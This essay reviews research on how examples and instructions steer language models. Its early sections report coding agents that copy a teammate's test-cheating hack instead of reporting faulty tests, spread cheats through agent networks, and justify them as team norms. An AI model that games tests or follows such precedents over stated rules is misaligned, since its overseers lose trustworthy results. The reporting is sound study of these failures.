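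The location of the warning may also matter. A note in the shared file, above an honest agent's code, barely reduced copying, with 78 of 84 agents copying when the note was present and 81 when it wasn't. A chat message in which the cheater endorsed the cheat also had no effect, so if agents were looking for permission, a teammate's endorsement apparently didn't provide it.

Admitting in the file that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, from 61% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna, even though the cheat still worked just as well. Some agents may previously have taken the faulty test as a real requirement and the accepted cheat as a reasonable way to meet it. Labeling the file as informational in a header had little effect on GPT-4.1, which still copied the cheat 80% of the time.

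Clearer instructions can also help, at least when no teammate has cheated. Vaid's problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which tested an older model, GPT-5, with several versions of the instructions, all of which forbade changes to the tests. With the loosest version, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the problems. When the instructions also told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to work around the test, it cheated on 1%. OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33% with those stricter instructions. Vaid's agents had similar instructions and a way to abort, so these measures don't reliably prevent an agent from copying a cheat it has seen.

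### Carrying over to a new problem

Vaid also gave agents a second problem with an empty file. When the second problem came in the same conversation, agents cheated on it 70% of the time if the first problem's file had contained an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if that file had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore disappeared without the earlier conversation, as one would expect of in-context learning.

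The effect also depended on the setting. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Yet when the agents moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule, possibly because nothing in the networks had marked the cheats as accepted.

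Examples of narrow misbehaviour in an ordinary few-shot prompt can lead a model to misbehave more generally. Afonin et al. (2026) found that 16 such examples had this effect in 1% to 24% of cases, depending on the model and the subject. Telling the models to put safety first reduced the effect, and telling them to put the context first increased it.

### Differences between models

In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while every OpenAI model tested cheated more when it saw one. By contrast, in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more than an OpenAI model did. They trained small models that learned to cheat, then showed other models some of the code those small models wrote, as reference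 solutions to other problems. The table shows how often models copied one kind of cheat. The last column covers only problems where the model's first attempt failed and it could try again.

| Model | 3 examples | 10 examples | 3 examples, after failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 66.7% |
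| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 14.5% |

The two studies used different model versions and measured different things. Hu and colleagues' prompt described the examples as solutions that had passed an automated grader, and it contained no rule against cheating. A model that copied the examples had apparent approval to do so, so the results don't show how Claude Opus 4.7 would behave under Vaid's rule. GPT-5.5 used the cheat at a low rate on first attempts but more often after failing, so the low rate doesn't mean it was unable to cheat.

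They also found that comments justifying a cheat became more common and more convincing along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, each of which learned from the previous agent's code. Ten examples from the sixth agent led Qwen3-235B to copy the cheat 87.1% of the time, compared with 15.6% for examples from the original source. The more convincing comments may explain the increase, but the later agents had also made the cheat look more like normal code.

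*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) provides independent evidence about Claude. The researchers gave 420 teams similar impossible problems and added a scripted teammate who admitted cheating, reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent. Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in any condition, although more than 90% of the agents running on each model read the teammate's message.

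Other models were more easily influenced. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78.3% of the time with a silent teammate, 98.3% with a cheating one, and 45.0% with an honest one. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and never read the message, so the teammate couldn't affect it. Across all seven models, the cheating teammate raised the cheating rate only from 62.9% to 66.2%, because several models already cheated almost always or never.

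The cheating teammate had also claimed that "everyone does it", and 13.7% of the agents that then cheated justified their behaviour as normal, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. Some called it "the team norm". This fits the permission explanation. However, the instructions forbade only changes to the test file and promised acceptance when all tests passed, so an agent could cheat by violating the specification without breaking that prohibition.

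### When following the rule costs nothing

Vaid's results come from a single author and a single kind of task, and about 80% of the agents ran on one model. Most experiments began with a planted cheat, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. In every task, following the rule meant failing a test, whereas other studies test cases where a model can follow an instruction just as easily as an example.

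Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, told 13 models to give a fixed answer, such as "USA", to every question. The prompt then showed up to 50 earlier turns in which the assistant had answered "EU" instead. Giving either answer takes no skill, so the examples couldn't have helped by supplying a method. The average rate of following the instruction, across five such instructions and different numbers of turns, ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the model. After three turns that broke the instruction, only six of the 13 models still followed it more than half the time.

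Compliance also depended on what the instruction asked for. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-answer instructions 87% of the time when they fitted its values or the facts, but 6% of the time when they didn't. With reasoning enabled, GPT-5.2's average rose from 17% to 64%. The models may have taken the user's lack of objection as permission, or they may have continued the pattern. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) found that even one sentence using a word differently could reverse an instruction about that word's meaning, though it tested only Qwen2.5-14B.

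Agents follow written rules much more often when the conflicting examples are in existing code. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, asked coding agents to add a feature to a project whose existing code all followed one convention. A written rule that called for another convention and explicitly took priority succeeded in 59 of 60 trials. A code example of the new convention succeeded in 38, and with no guidance the agents never used it. In Xu and Wu (2026), *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, 90.1% of agents' choices followed an outdated instruction file, even though all the existing code contradicted it. Adding one sentence that gave the code priority raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

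Xu and Wu attribute this to training that ranks instructions above anything a model reads through a tool. That can't be the whole explanation, because Vaid's agents also read their teammates' code through a tool and still followed it over the rule. A likely reason for the difference is that an agent loses nothing by obeying a rule about conventions, while an honest agent in Vaid's experiments had to submit code that failed or give up.

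In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) told 12 models acting as purchasing assistants about an environmental regulation that required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as others. When the prompt mentioned a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier only 8% of the time. This rose to 92% when the prompt added that another company had been fined. News that another company had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in only two models. Picking a cheaper supplier requires no special method, so these changes must have come from what the news implied about enforcement.

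The charity should delete the sample answer that breaks its rent rule. If software retrieves the examples and might bring back similar ones, the charity can add a sentence giving the rule priority over the examples. It should then test the assistant with questions from tenants who badly want to hear that they can stop paying, because the assistant may follow the rule in easy cases but break it when following it would disappoint the user.

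## How far examples steer models that have been trained to follow instructions

Nearly every model that copied a cheat or broke a stated rule in those experiments was post-trained, so post-training doesn't stop examples from working. It could still weaken their effect, because it makes the responses a developer prefers more probable and the alternatives less so. In the formula for prior and evidence, an alternative then has a lower prior, so it takes more examples to bring it out.

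### How training could sharpen a prior

Reinforcement learning usually rewards good responses and penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result of such training as

π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

where π_base(y|x) is the probability that the original model responds to prompt x with y, r is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty and so a stronger push from the reward. Training therefore changes the log odds between two responses by β times the difference in their rewards.

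Suppose β is 10 and the developer's preferred manner earns 0.5 more reward than some other manner. The other manner's log odds then fall by 5, so a probability of 1% (log odds of −4.6) becomes about 0.007%. If the evidence from examples grows as the square root of their number, raising the other manner's probability to 50% would take about 92 examples instead of 21.

This calculation assumes the reward difference is the same whatever the prompt contains. A company could instead reward a model for matching the examples in its prompt, and post-training would then make examples more effective. Only measurements can show which effect is larger.

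### Base models against their tuned versions

Sorensen and colleagues made this comparison with Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. These tasks require more than general ability. In some, the model has to predict how a particular person will answer a survey or which chatbot reply that person will prefer. In others, it has to continue a series of random draws or write another text of the same kind.

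The researchers tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt had a description of the task and as many examples as fit in about 1,024 tokens. They tried three prompt formats with the tuned models and used the results from the best one. The table compares the tuned versions with the base versions. "Probability" is the probability the model assigned to the actual output.

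| What they measured | Comparisons | Worse | No significant change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering: accuracy | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Steering: probability, Gemma and Qwen | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering: probability, Llama | 25 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Steering: probability of free text | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| General ability: accuracy | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

Two of the seven improvements in steering came from predicting people's preferences between chatbot replies, a task close to what post-training optimises. The published counts for accuracy add up to one less than the stated totals.

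Tuning harmed the models' probabilities much more than the accuracy of their most likely answers. On a task based on the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%. But its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the typical probability it gave to a person's real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. The tuned model was far too confident. This mainly affects people who want varied outputs or accurate probabilities, since the model's most likely answer was right almost as often as before.

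Some kinds of steering didn't get worse after tuning. In the number game, where the models predicted one person's judgements from that person's earlier ones, all three tuned models were 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points more accurate than their base versions.

The short prompts also limit what the result shows. If a strong prior is the problem, more examples should eventually overcome it, but prompts of about 1,000 tokens leave little room for enough examples to test this.

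### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen and colleagues then designed a form of post-training that teaches models to use examples:

1. Start with a base model and pick a task from the training part of Spectrum Suite.
2. Write out the description of the task, but omit it one time in five.
3. Add the task's inputs and outputs in random order, with an end marker after each output.
4. Train the model to predict only the outputs. If the description is missing, skip the first output, because nothing indicates what it should be.
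5. Go through the data only once, so that the model learns the spread of possible outputs instead of memorising particular ones.

The first output trains the model to spread its probability over everything that fits the description, and each later output trains it to adjust to the earlier examples.

On tasks from data sources not used in training, the new models mostly matched their base versions. On multiple-choice tasks, they were about as accurate in 10 of 15 comparisons, more accurate in three and less accurate in two. They gave the right answer a higher probability than the base versions did in 14 of the 15. On general ability tests, they also performed about as well as base models, and so usually worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models.

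Because the method starts from a base model, these results show only how to avoid losing the ability to be steered by examples, not how to restore it. One variant started from instruction-tuned models instead. Before the extra training, these models' average loss on multiple-choice steering tasks was 2.62 times that of the standard Spectrum-Tuned models. Afterwards it was 1.08 times, slightly better than the base models' 1.19. One pass through 38,800 sequences restored the ability, so instruction tuning had probably suppressed it without destroying it.

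*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It studied prompts that contradict facts a model learned in training. Instruction tuning left the responsible attention heads in place but adjusted them, so that the model was less likely to accept a terse contradiction. A coherent passage could still change its answer. Full sample replies might therefore influence a tuned model more than bare labels do, though the experiment was about facts and didn't test few-shot prompts.

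Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the loss: very strong priors, too much training on tasks with a single right answer, and overfitting to particular benchmarks. They leave testing these to future research, but one of their experiments bears on the second. They trained base models on 3,900 sequences from tasks with right answers, then asked for 100 outputs on tasks with many valid ones. With three examples in the prompt, the trained models produced an average of 21.2 different valid outputs, compared with 37.2 for base models and 21.5 for instruction-tuned ones. But they predicted no worse than the base models on steering tasks. Training on single answers may therefore explain the loss of variety better than the loss of steerability, although this training was much lighter than the training companies give their models. The overconfidence on the survey task fits the first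 cause, strong priors.

### Increasing the pressure on purpose

Commercial post-training mixes so many goals that it is hard to tell which part causes a loss. Dierking and colleagues isolated one by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday decisions that involve a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. Each training run consistently favoured one side.

The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. They also got worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the opposite side, even on topics the training hadn't covered. This decline grew with more training steps and larger values of β, as the strong-prior explanation predicts.

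Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models could still recognise which of two answers expressed the opposite side's values. On most questions where steering failed, the models couldn't. Training only on recognition questions restored much of the lost steerability and mostly preserved the new default. The researchers conclude that most steering failures came from not recognising the matching answer, and only a small share from refusal.

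A simpler possibility is that the models had learned to pick the favoured option regardless of the question. They would then fail both the recognition and steering prompts, which were identical except for the task. Some of the models that no longer picked the opposite side's option could still argue for that side in their own words, which suggests that they understood it, but they lost this ability too with more training.

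This study steered models with instructions rather than examples, and its training was deliberately one-sided. It shows that post-training can reduce steerability, but it doesn't measure how much steerability commercial models have lost.

It is hard for outsiders to measure how far examples steer the strongest instruction-trained models, because companies often don't release the base versions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its latest models, also tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities because the models don't support them. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the full comparison on these models that Sorensen and colleagues made with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters.

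Some strong post-trained models do respond to a few examples. Ten were enough to make Claude Opus 4.7 copy one kind of cheat most of the time. But the cheat helped the model pass its tests, so the result is little evidence of how well examples would teach it one person's taste or opinions.

### Worked solutions and reasoning models

In mathematics, examples have also lost much of their value because strong models can solve the problems without them. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* also found that a scoring error had exaggerated the earlier benefit of examples. The prompts asked models to put the answer in a box, but common scoring programs took the last number in the response. A model without examples could box the right answer, add a sentence containing another number, and get no credit. Examples ending with "So the answer is" and the number prevented this. Once the researchers corrected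 the scoring, prompts without examples gave the best results on school arithmetic.

They also replaced parts of the examples with "xxx" under the original scoring. Accuracy fell gradually as they hid more, and hiding everything reduced it to the level without examples. Keeping only the closing phrase still gave better accuracy than using no examples. In another test, replacing half the words with "XXX" didn't noticeably hurt the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The examples had mainly taught the answer format. But in weak or old models such as Llama 2 7B, worked solutions improved reasoning even with corrected scoring.

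Worked solutions can lower the accuracy of models trained to reason at length. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave such models up to three detailed solutions, written by DeepSeek-R1, to problems that closely resembled the query. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On graduate-level science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4% to 8%.

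The researchers blame superficial copying and a failure to transfer the underlying method. In one case, the sample solution listed every pair of neighbouring items that a rule prohibited. The query prohibited choosing three chairs in a row. The model should have borrowed the method of listing what the rule prohibits, but it prohibited pairs of chairs instead. Their illustration of copying is less convincing, because the copied step was correct. A model had to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22, and it copied from the example the idea of two groups that each add up to 18. Divisibility by 11 does require the digits in odd and even positions to add up to 18 each.

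Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that some models do better with many more examples. Qwen3-14B solved 66.2% of geometry problems with 16 worked solutions and 73.1% with 128, and the reasoning it wrote became 24% shorter. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 also improved with more examples, but Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, could get worse.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues retrieved the most similar problems, an approach that Chung and colleagues found worse on reasoning tasks than choosing the least similar ones. Problems that sound alike can need different methods. One study also used long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 as its solutions, while the other used solutions supplied with the datasets. Still, an improvement from 16 to 128 examples doesn't prove that 16 were better than none.

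Worked solutions also carry an implicit signal about length. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model, found that longer sample solutions generally raised base models' scores on a mathematics test. On harder problems, examples could restrict how long a model reasoned, so the developers left them out. However, two other base models, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did much worse on hard problems without examples.

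### What developers recommend

The companies' advice in late 2026 differs in emphasis. In its guide, Anthropic recommends examples that are relevant to the actual use, marked off by tags, and varied enough that Claude doesn't pick up "unintended patterns". This advice applies to all its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic also warns that a prompt's formatting can affect the response's formatting, so even an instruction can act as an accidental example of style.

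OpenAI's page for GPT-6.2 has no advice on few-shot examples. It offers paragraphs of instructions on tone, persistence and coding style that developers can adapt. It does recommend a reference image for visual work, because an image can supply "details that are hard to describe in words". The same reasoning would apply to sample replies that show a tone.

OpenAI's general guide, written for the earlier GPT-5.5, still has a section on few-shot prompts, which advises developers to show a diverse range of inputs. OpenAI's older advice for o-series models is to match examples very closely to the instructions, since discrepancies may lead to poor results. An OpenAI help page recommends starting with no examples, then trying a couple, and fine-tuning if neither works.

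Google remains the most enthusiastic about examples. Its Gemini guide recommends always including them, with consistent formatting, but warns that too many can make a model overfit to them. For Gemini 3, it also stresses precise and direct instructions. An earlier version of the guide advised showing a pattern to follow rather than one to avoid, but the 2026 version dropped this advice. The earlier version contrasted a poem under the heading "Don't end haikus with a question" with another under "Always end haikus with an assertion". This comparison couldn't show which kind of example works better, because the instruction changed along with the example. In the SPICA experiments, however, showing a bad response next to a good one improved GPT-4o's replies.

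None of these guides gives measurements to support its advice on examples. Their advice probably differs partly because the companies have different tasks in mind. OpenAI's newest page is mostly about long tasks that an agent carries out alone, and a full example of one could run to many pages.

### Showing and telling

An instruction is better for a rule that people can put into words, particularly one with exceptions or an exact limit. It can also include a reason. Anthropic's guide replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and can't pronounce them. Claude can apply that reason to symbols the instruction doesn't mention. The housing charity could tell its assistant that replies go out as text messages, a reason that four short answers can't convey.

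When an instruction states the rule in full, examples may not help. Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, asked models who had won a football shootout under altered rules, such as one point for every miss. Without examples, ordinary models were right about 90% of the time and two reasoning models were right 100% of the time. Adding three correct examples lowered accuracy. The researchers aimed to find failures rather than explain them, and they tested mostly old or small models, so newer models may not have this problem.

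Examples work better where people can recognise the right response more easily than they can define it. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), a comparison of prompting methods for classifying texts, adding four examples to the prompt helped most on subjective tasks. When Qwen3-8B answered without written reasoning, the examples raised its score by 10.3 points on detecting sarcasm but lowered it on sorting questions by type. A definition of sarcasm leaves many borderline cases undecided, and examples show what the people who labelled the data counted as sarcasm.

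Sorensen and colleagues tested descriptions and examples separately and together. On 22 tasks with many valid outputs, they counted how many different valid ones a model produced in 100 attempts:

| Model | Description only | Three examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum-Tuned | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

Base models needed examples because fewer than a fifth of their outputs were valid with only a description. Instruction-tuned models followed the description well but kept giving the same few outputs. Examples nearly doubled the variety of those outputs, and adding the description brought no further gain. For the other two kinds of model, a description and examples together worked best. These figures measure variety, which is not the goal of a developer who wants one consistent manner.

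Another way to combine examples and instructions is to turn the examples into instructions first. In a method by Wang and colleagues, the model compares a worked example with the query and writes down which parts of the approach carry over. It then solves the query using these notes, without seeing the example's solution. This raised GPT-4.1's score on the 2025 AIME from 34% to 48%, which is about four more of the 30 problems. The reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points.

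This approach depends on the model's ability to state what matters in an example. It is reasonable to rely on that ability for a method of solving equations, but models often misstate a hidden rule even when they can apply it. If the charity's assistant turned the four sample answers into notes, it might write "always refer the tenant to a lawyer" and then follow that more strictly than it would have followed the examples. A person should therefore check such notes before the notes replace the examples.

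The charity could write an instruction for referrals, with the reason for it, and use examples for the sympathetic tone. To check whether the tone also needs an instruction, it can ask the assistant the same 100 questions with four prompts: one with no tone instruction or examples, one with only the instruction, one with only the examples, and one with both. Suppose that 20% of replies are sympathetic with neither, 45% with the instruction and 55% with the examples. If the two acted as independent evidence, their effects on the log odds would add up, and about 80% of replies would be sympathetic with both. A result near 60% would mean that the instruction and the examples mostly convey the same thing, so the charity could drop the instruction about tone.
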